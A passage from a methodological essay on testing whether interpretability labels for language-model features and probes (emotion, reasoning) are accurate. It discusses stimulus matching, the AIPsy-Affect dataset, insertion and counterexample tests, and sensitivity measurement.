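For these reasons, Sassenhagen and Alday recommend using both matching and regression. Rough matching makes the two sets overlap, and regression then adjusts for the small remaining differences.

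### Controls that remove part of the concept

Matching on more properties is not always better. Perry's simulations include a case that researchers still dispute. In one set of lexical decision data for less common words, people responded significantly faster to concrete words than to abstract ones in 632 of 1,000 simulated experiments. That number fell to 95 when Perry also matched the words on the age at which people learn them (age of acquisition). In another set of data, for reading aloud, the same matching led to faster responses to abstract words in 569 experiments, although those experiments shared many of the same words.

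Perry concludes that age of acquisition is an important confound. Other researchers have argued that it is partly the same thing as meaning, because children first learn words for things they can see and touch. If so, matching on age of acquisition also removes some of the concreteness being tested, and we should expect a null result. The drop from 632 to 95 fits both views. When Perry matched the words on concreteness, the effect of age of acquisition only fell from 987 experiments to 974, so concreteness does not explain that effect. But this does not show how much of the difference in concreteness remains once words are matched on age of acquisition.

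Suppose a feature is labeled "technical vocabulary". Technical words are rare in general text, and rarity is arguably part of what makes a word technical. A test matched on frequency will compare fairly common technical words, such as "protein" and "software", with equally common everyday words. A feature that responds to "phosphorylation" and "eigenvalue" might fail this test and still deserve its label. But without the matching, a feature that responds to rare words of any kind would pass.

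To separate the effect of rarity from that of technical meaning, a researcher can include words that are rare but not technical, such as "galoshes", and words that are technical but common, such as "software", and report the results with and without matching. If the feature is active on "phosphorylation" and "galoshes" but not on "software", it responds to rare words. If it is active only on "phosphorylation", "rare technical terms" would be a more accurate label than "technical vocabulary" or "rare words".

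Surprisal needs particular care because it is computed from the model's own predictions. Consider a feature labelled "agreement errors", tested with pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". A model that has learned English agreement will assign higher surprisal to "is". Matching the pairs on surprisal would therefore keep only the errors that the model predicts to be as likely as the correct form, which are probably the ones it fails to detect. Trott and colleagues warn that matching on surprisal can leave an unrepresentative set of stimuli in this way. The feature would not activate on most of the remaining errors, and the researcher would count each one as a miss.

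## Emotion stimuli without emotion words

Texts about anger often contain words such as "furious", and matching on frequency or length does not remove these words. The alternative is to write texts that convey an emotion without naming it. In April 2026, Keeman, a clinical psychologist, released AIPsy-Affect, a set of 480 short English texts written this way, most of them in matched pairs.

### How the texts are built

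| Group | Texts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 192 | 8 emotions × 6 domains × 4 texts |
| Neutral | 192 | a matched partner for each emotional text |
| Moderate | 48 | milder situations, from three of the domains |
| Vivid neutral | 48 | detailed scenes with no human stakes, such as a lathe machining brass |

The eight emotions come from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's scheme: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. A rage text must not contain "furious", its synonyms, related forms such as "fury", or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the texts against an emotion lexicon and rewrote those that broke the rule.

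The domains are financial betrayal, professional violations, medical or institutional failure, caring for others, inheritance, and events witnessed in public. Every emotion occurs in every domain. If all the rage texts were about money, a feature for financial trouble would look like a feature for rage. With this design, that feature would also be active on financial texts about grief or terror, and inactive on texts about rage in a hospital.

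In one rage text, a father has thrown papers across the floor. The papers show that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed six withdrawals, each just too small to trigger a report. In the week of the last withdrawal, the brother sat at the father's table and advised him to save more for his daughter. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the matching neutral text, the father has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4%, the deposits are automatic, and he adds the figures to a spreadsheet.

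The two texts have the same characters and nearly the same length (82 and 81 words), but they are matched texts, not a minimal pair. "Thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" appear only in the rage text, and "sorted", "deposits" and "automatic" only in the neutral one. Keeman correctly argues that whatever distinguishes the two sets cannot be relying on emotion keywords, but it could be relying on other words that differ.

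### What the checks found

Keeman ran three existing tools on the texts. One was VADER, a sentiment lexicon that combines positive and negative values for individual words. It still separated the emotional texts from the neutral ones, with what Keeman reports as a rank-biserial correlation of 0.312. That number is in fact the test statistic U divided by the number of possible comparisons between an emotional and a neutral text:

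U / (192 × 192) = 11,500.5 / 36,864 = 0.312

The emotional text has the lower sentiment score in 68.8% of comparisons, counting ties as half. This is an AUROC of 0.69, and the usual rank-biserial correlation would be 0.376.

None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words that VADER found names an emotion. The most common include "hand", "block", "clean" and "death". The scores also tend to have the wrong sign, with slightly positive medians for rage and grief and negative ones for amazement and admiration. Keeman concludes that VADER is responding to the situations and not to leaked emotion words. This is convincing, but a detector can still use a word like "death" to decide whether a text is emotional. Psychologists call such words emotion-laden. *What distinguishes emotion-label words from emotion-laden words?* contrasts "joy" and "anger", which name a state, with "murderer" and "birthday",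 which may evoke one. AIPsy-Affect excludes words that name the target emotion but keeps emotion-laden ones.

The emotional texts contained slightly fewer emotion words than the neutral ones, according to the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to Plutchik's eight emotions. The lexicon also could not reliably distinguish the eight emotions.

The third tool was a contextual classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on Reddit comments to recognise seven classes of emotion. The average probability it assigned to a text being emotional was 0.439 for the emotional texts, 0.287 for the moderate texts and 0.236 for the neutral ones. Its AUROC for emotional against neutral texts, calculated as for VADER, was 0.73. By this measure, a lexicon of individual words did almost as well as a model that uses context.

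The classifier named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional texts, compared with 82.5% of a set of keyword-rich texts. The 5.2% is below the chance level of 14.3% because the classifier mostly guessed disgust. The keyword-rich texts came from a different, crowdsourced collection, so the two sets also differ in authorship and style. Adding an emotion word to the same texts would give a cleaner comparison.

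No independent readers rated the texts. Keeman acknowledges this and plans a version by several clinicians. Keeman also warns that the loathing texts may contain indirect cues, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", and that the neutral texts paired with the positive ones may be less interesting. All the texts are in the third person, so they cannot be used to test a feature for the speaker's own anger.

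### Detecting an emotion and naming it

AIPsy-Affect grew out of a smaller set of 96 emotional texts in three domains, with 96 neutral partners. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, ran these through six models and trained linear probes on the activations. One kind of probe separated emotional from neutral texts, and another identified which of the eight emotions a text conveyed. For comparison, Keeman trained probes of the second kind on 80 crowdsourced texts that name their emotions. The scores are AUROC values:

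| Model | Detecting emotion, no keywords | Depth at which detection levels off | Naming it, with keywords | Naming it, no keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruct | 1.000 | 25% | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 38% | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 1.000 | 9% | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 13% | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 1.000 | 10% | 1.000 | 0.987 |
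| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 12% | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Scores for naming the emotion fell by 1.1 to 6.6 points without keywords, while scores for detecting emotion were perfect. Keeman infers two mechanisms, an early one that detects emotional significance and a later one that identifies the emotion and partly depends on keywords. The gap in scores is weak evidence for this. Choosing among eight emotions is harder than deciding whether a text is emotional, so a single mechanism could produce the same gap.

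People show a somewhat similar pattern. *Effects of Valence and Emotional Intensity* describes experiments in which people read short stories and then a sentence naming the main character's emotion. They read the sentence more slowly when the emotion did not fit the story, even if it was correctly positive or negative. But in another experiment, reading times were the same for the specific emotion, a synonym, and a broadly similar emotion. Readers seem to infer roughly what a character feels without settling on an exact word.

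The best evidence against keyword detection comes from training probes on one set of texts and testing them on the other. Keeman's naming probes, trained on the keyword-rich texts, scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the texts without keywords. A probe that detected only words such as "furious" and "devastated" could not have done this. Naming probes trained on the texts without keywords scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on the keyword-rich texts.

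### What leftover vocabulary could explain

Keeman treats early, perfect detection as a sign that models register emotional meaning. Leftover vocabulary could produce the same result. The probes read the activation at a colon that follows the text. Suppose that attention in an early layer simply averages the embeddings of the n preceding tokens, where e(wₜ) is the initial vector for token wₜ. A linear probe with weights v and offset b then computes

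v · [(1/n) Σ e(wₜ)] + b = (1/n) Σ [v · e(wₜ)] + b

Each token adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of its position in the text. This is a word-count classifier, even though it runs on a model's activations. If "withdrawal" and "died" tend to appear in emotional texts and "automatic" and "updated" in neutral ones, the classifier could separate the sets without any representation of emotion.

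The direct test is to train a word-count classifier on the pairs from five domains, try it on the sixth, and repeat this for each domain. Neither of Keeman's papers reports this test or how well a detection probe works on a domain it was not trained on. VADER and the NRC lexicon are not substitutes for the classifier, because their word values are fixed in advance and cannot be adjusted to reflect that "automatic" marks a neutral text. If the word-count classifier fell to chance on new domains and the probe's score stayed near 1, vocabulary would be a poor explanation for the probe's performance.

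Keeman also tested whether the probe detects vivid writing rather than emotion, by applying it to 24 vivid texts about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. At layer 10, the probe classified none as emotional and gave them an average probability of 0.04. At layer 0, where Keeman describes the probe as "effectively a bag-of-words classifier", the average was 0.32 and some texts scored above 0.5. The later layers therefore probably add information beyond vocabulary. However, a well-trained word-count classifier might also reject these texts, because texts about tidal flats share few words with texts about theft and bereavement.

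Other studies measured how well word counts alone predict emotion or sentiment. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) probed Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on descriptions of situations, some of which name the emotion. The probe picked the right emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, and a word-count classifier did so 54.6% of the time. Since chance was 10%, the classifier's gain over guessing was 83% of the probe's. The share varies with the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier scored an AUROC of 0.83 on sentiment, while a method using model activations scored 0.97. The paper attributes the difference to expressions such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

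### Stories written under a word ban

For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which appeared in the same month as AIPsy-Affect, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 stories covering 171 emotions and 100 topics. They instructed Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, although Keeman counts the stories among the collections that mark emotions with words. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions to get a direction called an emotion vector.

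In a passage Keeman quotes, Sofroniew and colleagues caution that probes built from such stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". Their own example of desperation, about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife, shows the problem. It omits the word "desperate" but contains much of the vocabulary that usually surrounds it.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how well that vocabulary predicts a story's emotion. The test used static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged these vectors over each story, ignoring word order. The original stories are not public, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model from the same prompt. On topics held out of training, the averages separated each emotion from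 the others with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88. When used to choose among all twelve emotions, they were right 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most frequent emotion. Even directions built from the emotion words' own vectors, without any stories, were right 28% to 33% of the time.

As these figures show, an AUROC in the high 0.80s can go with an accuracy of about half, so the fall in Keeman's naming scores from 0.999 to 0.933 may correspond to a larger fall in accuracy. But Barenholtz's test is not a direct check on AIPsy-Affect, because it separates emotions from one another rather than emotional texts from matched neutrals. Barenholtz's test on sentences about pain and matched controls is closer. Reviewers had concluded that the difference between these sentences was not lexical because their keyword baselines reached 0.73 at best. Averaged word vectors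 reached between 0.85 and 0.88, and language models between 0.91 and 1.00. A weak lexical baseline can therefore make vocabulary look less important than it is.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), however, provides evidence that emotion vectors do more than detect emotion words. Hollowell generated a new set of 205,200 stories, found no banned words in a sample of 300, and built emotion vectors for Gemma 2 27B. In ordinary documents that contain a vector's own emotion word, the vector's highest activation fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Hollowell also compared the vectors with human ratings of emotions. The correlation for how pleasant an emotion is was already 0.48 in the model's token embeddings and rose to 0.72 about two-thirds of the way through the network. The correlation for arousal, or how intense an emotion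 is, rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Individual words therefore account for much of the correlation with pleasantness but little of the correlation with arousal.

Situation, like vocabulary, can be confounded with emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that emotion vectors may track kinds of situation, such as having few options left under pressure, which people happen to describe in emotional terms. Sofroniew and colleagues also acknowledge, in a passage Peiris quotes, that details of the story settings may partly confound their vectors. Crossing six domains in AIPsy-Affect helps control for setting but does less to control for the kind of event, since the rage texts probably involve a wrong and the grief texts a loss, whatever the domain.

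Barenholtz sees more promise in another test by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. A similar test for fear could describe a child missing for ten minutes or ten hours. Averaged word vectors would differ little between these cases.

### Crossing the emotion with the keyword

It is also possible to keep the vocabulary exactly the same:

| Anger | No anger |
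|---|---|
| My brother emptied my daughter's college fund without my permission. | My brother emptied my daughter's college fund with my permission. |
| My brother returned my new car with a dent. | My brother returned my new car without a dent. |

Both columns contain the same words the same number of times. A detector that only adds up values for individual words gives both columns the same total, so it cannot tell them apart on average. As in the key story, the columns differ in how the words combine.

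These sentences and AIPsy-Affect still cover only half of what the label "anger" predicts. Removing keywords tests for misses, and the neutral texts can reveal some false alarms, such as a response to family finances, but neither can reveal a false alarm to the keyword itself. The four short texts that separated anger from the word "furious" crossed the two, but they also differed in many other words. A tighter design crosses them within one text:

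*His brother had emptied the college fund [without/with] his permission. Across the room, a clerk typed at a [furious/steady] pace.*

The measurement is the highest activation from "his permission" to the end. The four versions differ there only in the adjective, and both adjectives should be single tokens. The possible explanations predict different patterns:

| The feature responds to | a: without, furious | b: without, steady | c: with, furious | d: with, steady |
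|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | active | active | silent | silent |
| The word "furious" | active | silent | active | silent |
| Either one | active | active | active | silent |
| Only the two together | active | silent | silent | silent |
| Withdrawals of money | active | active | active | active |
| Statements that someone is angry | silent | silent | silent | silent |

Three contrasts summarise the four activations:

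effect of emotion = ½[(a + b) − (c + d)]

effect of keyword = ½[(a + c) − (b + d)]

interaction = ½[(a − b) − (c − d)]

If 1 means active and 0 means silent, a feature for anger gives 1, 0 and 0, and a feature for the word gives 0, 1 and 0. Emotion and keyword each have an effect of ½ on a feature that responds to either one, and also on a feature that needs both. The interaction distinguishes these two features because it is −½ for the one that responds to either and +½ for the one that needs both.

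AIPsy-Affect corresponds to columns b and d. In those columns, a feature that responds to anger gives the same results as one that responds to either anger or the word "furious", so a feature could pass on every pair in the set and still be active on "a furious pace". Testing the last row of the table requires another version that ends with "He was furious." A feature that is active only on that version responds to anger when the text states it, and its label should specify that condition.

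### From probes to SAE features

Keeman's findings all concern probes or interventions on whole activations and layers, and the emotion vectors are directions that researchers computed from labelled stories, so none of these results is about SAE features. A probe can weigh thousands of numbers to fit the distinction it is trained on. A score of 1.000 means that the activations contain enough information to separate the texts, but there may be no single SAE feature that separates them. Keeman recommends AIPsy-Affect for work on SAE features but reports no results for any, and Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, lists none among its published findings.

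Probe results also do not predict where such features will be. Keeman's detection probes levelled off in the first 38% of the layers, whereas *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) found that the SAE features affecting a model's choice of emotion are mainly in the middle and late layers.

Some studies still select emotion features using much looser contrasts. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) identified 310 such features by comparing eight emotional texts with eight neutral ones on subjects such as scheduling, cooking and weather. Some of these features could easily represent people or storytelling instead. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem. Its top-ranked feature for excitement promoted words such as "festival", "concert" and "camping", and its top feature for confusion promoted "street" and "sidewalk". These features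 seem to represent the places where the emotions occurred.

For a feature labelled "anger", AIPsy-Affect provides 24 rage texts, four from each domain, and their 24 neutral partners. The 168 texts for the other emotions can serve as hard negatives, since they also describe emotionally charged situations in the same domains. Suppose the feature is active on 20 of the rage texts and only one of their partners. This result would fit the label "anger", but it could also fit broader labels, which the hard negatives can test. If the feature were also active on most of the terror, grief and loathing texts, "distressing events" would be a better label. If it were active on the ecstasy and admiration texts as well, that label would also be too narrow.

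## Inserting cue words and searching for counterexamples

Keeman wrote 480 texts by hand to cover eight emotions. Few researchers could write texts by hand for every feature when a search returns a hundred candidates for each model and layer. George Ma and colleagues automated two tests in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* One inserts the words that most strongly activate a feature into ordinary text to see whether the words alone activate it. In the other, a language model searches for counterexamples to the feature's label. They tested the label "reasoning", which other researchers had given to features that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text.

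### How the tests work

The reasoning texts are chain-of-thought traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Ma and colleagues used one collection of traces for 1,000 hard mathematics problems and another for about 6,000 general questions. Their ordinary texts came from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut every text to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a form of standardised difference:

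d = (r̄ − n̄) / s, where s = √[(sᵣ² + sₙ²) / 2]

Here r̄ and n̄ are a feature's average activations on reasoning and ordinary texts, and sᵣ and sₙ are the standard deviations. Candidates also needed a d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a significant difference after correction for the number of features. The top 100 went on to the insertion test.

For each candidate, the researchers ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on them in the reasoning texts. They took 500 ordinary texts and inserted three of the feature's top ten tokens, for instance at the start, spread through the text or in place of random words. Other versions inserted sequences of two or three tokens. There were eight strategies in all, and the one with the largest effect decided the feature's class:

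| Class | d between texts with and without insertion | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | |

The search covered only context-dependent features, with at most 20 for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts that avoid the hypothesised pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the most activating reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if its activation was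 below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three false alarms and three misses, or after ten rounds.

### Most candidates responded to inserted words

Ma and colleagues report that between 45% and 90% of candidate features responded to inserted tokens across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection. None of the 248 remaining features they examined qualified as a reasoning feature.

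The first figure counts small effects together with large ones. An appendix gives the breakdown for three additional models, including two combinations slightly below the reported range:

| Model | Reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium | Small | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | mathematics | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
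| Gemma 2 9B | general | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B | mathematics | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | general | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

A d of 0.2 is a small shift. If activations are normally distributed, a text with inserted tokens will have a higher activation than one without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. "Driven by tokens" fairly describes many Llama features but very few Gemma 2 features.

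The texts from the search are often more persuasive than the percentages. One feature in Gemma 3 4B is active on "I" in "First, I need to", and Gemini activated it strongly with a text about coring an apple. Another feature responds to the same phrase but was inactive on a paraphrase about dividing nine cookies among three friends. If "reasoning" were the right label for these features, the cookie text should activate them more than the apple text does.

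The lists of candidate features are also evidence against the label. A feature for reasoning in general should appear in the lists for both mathematics and general questions, but in the Gemma 3 models the top 100 features for each shared only 11 to 32 features, depending on the model and layer.

Cutting every text to 64 tokens may have favoured opening phrases. A trace often begins with a restatement of the problem and a plan, so the first 64 tokens may contain more phrases like "First, I need to" than deduction. Longer excerpts might have produced different candidates.

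### Why an SAE might prefer cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose the activation vector on a reasoning text has two parts. One comes from a cue, such as the word "wait", and always has the same direction and size a. The other comes from the rest of the reasoning and varies from text to text. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and its squared size averages b².

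An SAE with the standard penalty, of strength λ, accepts some reconstruction error in return for smaller activations. In this simplified setting, it shrinks the amount in every direction by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue pays this cost once. The rest of the reasoning pays it in every direction, and the typical amount in each, b/√(k − 1), gets smaller as the number of directions grows. If R is the squared size of what survives from those k − 1 directions, its average satisfies

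E[R] ≤ b² · √(2/π) · (1/u) · exp(−u²/2), where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the code keeps 0.75 of the cue. When the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, u is 2.5 and at most 1.4% of its squared size survives. With only four directions, the exact formula behind the bound gives 42%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations.

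The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. The mathematics doesn't require the single direction to represent a word, so if the model had one direction that was active whenever it reasoned, the SAE would keep that direction just as easily. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE could lose reasoning that is spread across many directions, but whether reasoning is spread out in this way is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylized and say that it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train.

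### Problems with the insertion test

Using the best of eight strategies for each feature produces few false positives by chance. With 500 texts in each condition and no true effect, d has a standard error of about √(2/500) = 0.063. A d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors above zero, so the best of eight strategies would reach it by chance for fewer than one feature in a hundred. However, the paper's average effects, which range from 0.521 to 1.471 across its main combinations, reflect the most effective insertion for each feature and therefore overstate the effect of a typical insertion.

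Ma and colleagues compare the same texts with and without the inserted tokens, but their t-test treats the two sets as unrelated, which probably makes their counts too low. Suppose a feature's activations on ordinary texts have a standard deviation of 10, and insertion raises each of the 500 activations by 1.5. Then d is 0.15 and the feature counts as context-dependent, although it responded to the insertion in every text. A paired analysis, which measures the change within each text, would detect this response.

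More seriously, all eight strategies insert tokens from the feature's own list, and neither the paper nor its appendices report the effect of inserting irrelevant tokens. In one Gemma 3 12B layer, placing the tokens at the start was the best strategy for 69.7% of features. A text that opens with three disconnected words is odd whichever words they are, and some features may respond to that oddity. A control would insert equally frequent tokens from another feature's list in the same places. The difference between the two effects would be due to the tokens themselves.

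This control would probably not remove the large effects, since the researchers chose tokens that activate the feature. It could remove some of the small effects, which make up most of the responses in both Gemma 2 models.

Even a response that is specific to the cue does not exclude a response to reasoning. Consider two features with these invented activations:

| Text | Responds to the cue only | Responds to cue and reasoning |
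|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the cue | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with the cue inserted | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning, with the cue removed | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning, with the cue | 2 | 4 |

Insertion compares only the top two rows, where the two features respond identically. Both would count as token-driven, so neither would go on to the counterexample search, where paraphrases could have distinguished them. The label "reasoning" is too simple for either feature, but the label "the word 'wait'" would be wrong for the second. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

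### What the search can and cannot establish

Finding three false alarms and three misses proves that a feature makes both kinds of mistake, but it gives little information about how often. Suppose a feature is wrong on 10% of the texts that Gemini writes, in both directions. Ten rounds produce 50 texts to test for each kind of mistake, so the feature has a 79% chance of making at least three of each and failing the test, even if Gemini gets no better at fooling it between rounds.

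The number of rounds is more informative. According to an appendix, 31% of the searches for 153 features ended after one round and another 44% after two. A search can end after one round only if at least three of the five texts of each kind succeed as counterexamples. If a feature had a 10% error rate on each kind, this would happen less than once in 10,000 searches, so many of these features must have been wrong far more often on the texts Gemini wrote. Three searches ran to the limit of ten rounds. Gemini also made the final classification, based on all the evidence, and classified every feature as a confound.

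Some of the counterexamples are doubtful. The paper counts deliberative planning as reasoning, yet in one text that supposedly contains no reasoning, a prisoner works out how to escape through a ventilation shaft before the guards return. In another, someone decides how to check their car's tyre pressure. A feature for planning ought to be active on both. One supposed paraphrase of a reasoning text merely states that ethical risks in AI are greatest during data collection, so the feature's failure to activate on it is hardly a miss. In a few of the false alarms, pairs of asterisks surround the suspected trigger words, which adds a confound if the model also read the asterisks. Readers who judged each text without knowing its activation could remove the bad cases.

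The paper also has no positive control, meaning a feature known to deserve its label that passes the same tests. Without one, a result of zero out of 248 is hard to interpret, because a test that no feature could pass would give the same result. For example, inserting three French words into an English text would activate a feature that correctly detects French, and the insertion test would wrongly classify it as token-driven. The test is fair only if the inserted words do not themselves introduce the labelled property. "Wait" easily meets this condition, but "therefore" might not, because it may lead the model to treat the next clause as a conclusion.

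The candidates were also weak detectors from the start. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the 100 features with the highest AUROC had a mean of 0.667, so on average a feature scored a reasoning text above an ordinary one only about two times in three. Features like these are inactive or barely active on many reasoning texts, so misses are easy to find. Their failure shows that ranking features by contrast is a poor way to find a reasoning feature, but a better method might still find one.

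A later paper, *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to providing a positive control. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, then tested whether these SAEs could detect backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks without the usual cue, while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue "wait" but doesn't backtrack. They fixed the activation cut-off before testing on new texts. With the cues removed, one of their SAEs detected 66% of the backtracking, while two ordinary token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. So an SAE can at least partly pass this kind of test, and the token-level features do depend on cues. But a detector that misses a third of cases is far from meeting the strict definition that Ma and colleagues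 use.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by contrast. They acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, and that Gemini did not try every confound. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first possibility. They trained probes to distinguish eight operations in mathematical solutions, such as recalling a formula, deducing a fact or doing arithmetic. On Qwen3 8B the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the better of two classifiers that used only word counts. The probes still scored 0.919 on passages containing vocabulary typical of a different operation. The model's activations therefore carry information about reasoning steps beyond the words, even if no single SAE feature captures it.

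A feature that fails these tests can still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite studies in which features associated with reasoning altered a model's traces or strategies.

### Measuring how often a feature misses

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure how often a feature fails to activate on relevant texts instead of searching for individual failures. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they collect 15 short examples, ten from the top of its activation range and five from across the range. From these, GPT-4.1 mini writes ten new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the share of new texts that activate the feature.

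The method doesn't use a label. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added automatically written descriptions to the prompt, but the new texts activated the features less often. They suspect that the descriptions were sometimes too general. If so, this is direct evidence that a writer who follows a label such as "anger" produces texts that don't activate the feature.

They applied the method to 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

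A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor texts, so Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
| Real activating text | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
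| Text written for a different feature | 16 | all unrelated or weakly related |

The last two rows are controls of the kind missing from the reasoning study. They show that the annotators could recognise a matching text and reject one that didn't match. The annotators judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated, so poor writing explains few of the misses. But the check is small, and at least one of the researchers was among the annotators.

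Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The trend remained when the researchers adjusted for how often features are active, and it appeared in seven SAE designs.

These averages probably overstate how well the SAEs perform. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and at least 90% of the shortened examples still activated it. This filter removed 51% of features from the smallest of these SAEs and 79% from the largest, and it favours common features that need little context. Another limitation lowers the averages. In about 30% of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the feature, and features failed more often on these texts. Eight highly interpretable features scored zero, and the short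 lead-in may explain three of those scores.

Ten texts also give only a rough estimate of a single feature's sensitivity. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 will score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so the score is better suited to comparing SAEs than to judging one label.

High sensitivity doesn't make a label correct either. Because the prompt specifies texts exactly as varied as the examples, a feature active only on "furious" will score close to 1 even if its label is "anger". Sensitivity measures gaps within the range of texts already seen, while the audit by Huang and colleagues measured gaps within the range that the label covers. A researcher needs both to tell whether the feature or the label is at fault, since low sensitivity is a fault in the feature but a low score on the audit may be a fault in the label.

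### Turning counterexamples into an error rate

It works well to search first for the kinds of text that cause mistakes, then sample new texts of those kinds and count the mistakes. The count should exclude the counterexamples from the search, because the researcher selected them for being mistakes.

Suppose a search suggests that a "reasoning" feature responds to "First, I need to". The researcher fixes the version, prompt and sampling settings of a language model, then uses it to write 200 short accounts of household events that contain the phrase but no planning or inference. The same model, with the same prompt and settings, also rewrites 200 reasoning texts, each from a different source, without the phrase. The researcher finishes both sets before running the model under test. Readers who haven't seen the activations remove accounts that contain reasoning and rewrites that have lost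 it. The researcher sets the activation cut-off using separate practice texts.

If the feature is active on 30 of the 200 household accounts, the false alarm rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. If it is active on none of them, the true rate is probably below 3/200, or 1.5%. A search that fails to find a counterexample gives no such limit, because nobody knows how thorough the search was. Both calculations assume that the texts are independent, and 200 texts from one prompt may be too similar to count as independent.

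Two more sets of texts provide the missing controls. The first consists of household accounts containing an equally common phrase unrelated to the feature. The second consists of texts written for a different feature, one with a well-supported label, which is tested by the same procedure. If that feature also has a high error rate, the generator or the cut-off needs checking before anyone rewrites the label under test.

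The resulting rate applies only to the generator's texts. To estimate how the feature would behave on a corpus, the researcher also needs to know how common such texts are in it. Suppose the phrase appears in 0.5% of ordinary texts, and the feature is active on 80% of those and inactive on ordinary texts without the phrase. The feature then gives a false alarm on 0.4% of ordinary texts. If 1% of the corpus is reasoning and the feature detects 60% of it, about four in ten of its activations will be false alarms.

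## Items, templates and the statistics of generalising

If texts from one prompt or template are too similar to count as independent, the analysis has to estimate how many independent observations they amount to. Psycholinguists have argued about a version of this problem since the 1960s, and their solutions need only small changes to work for features.

### Clark's argument

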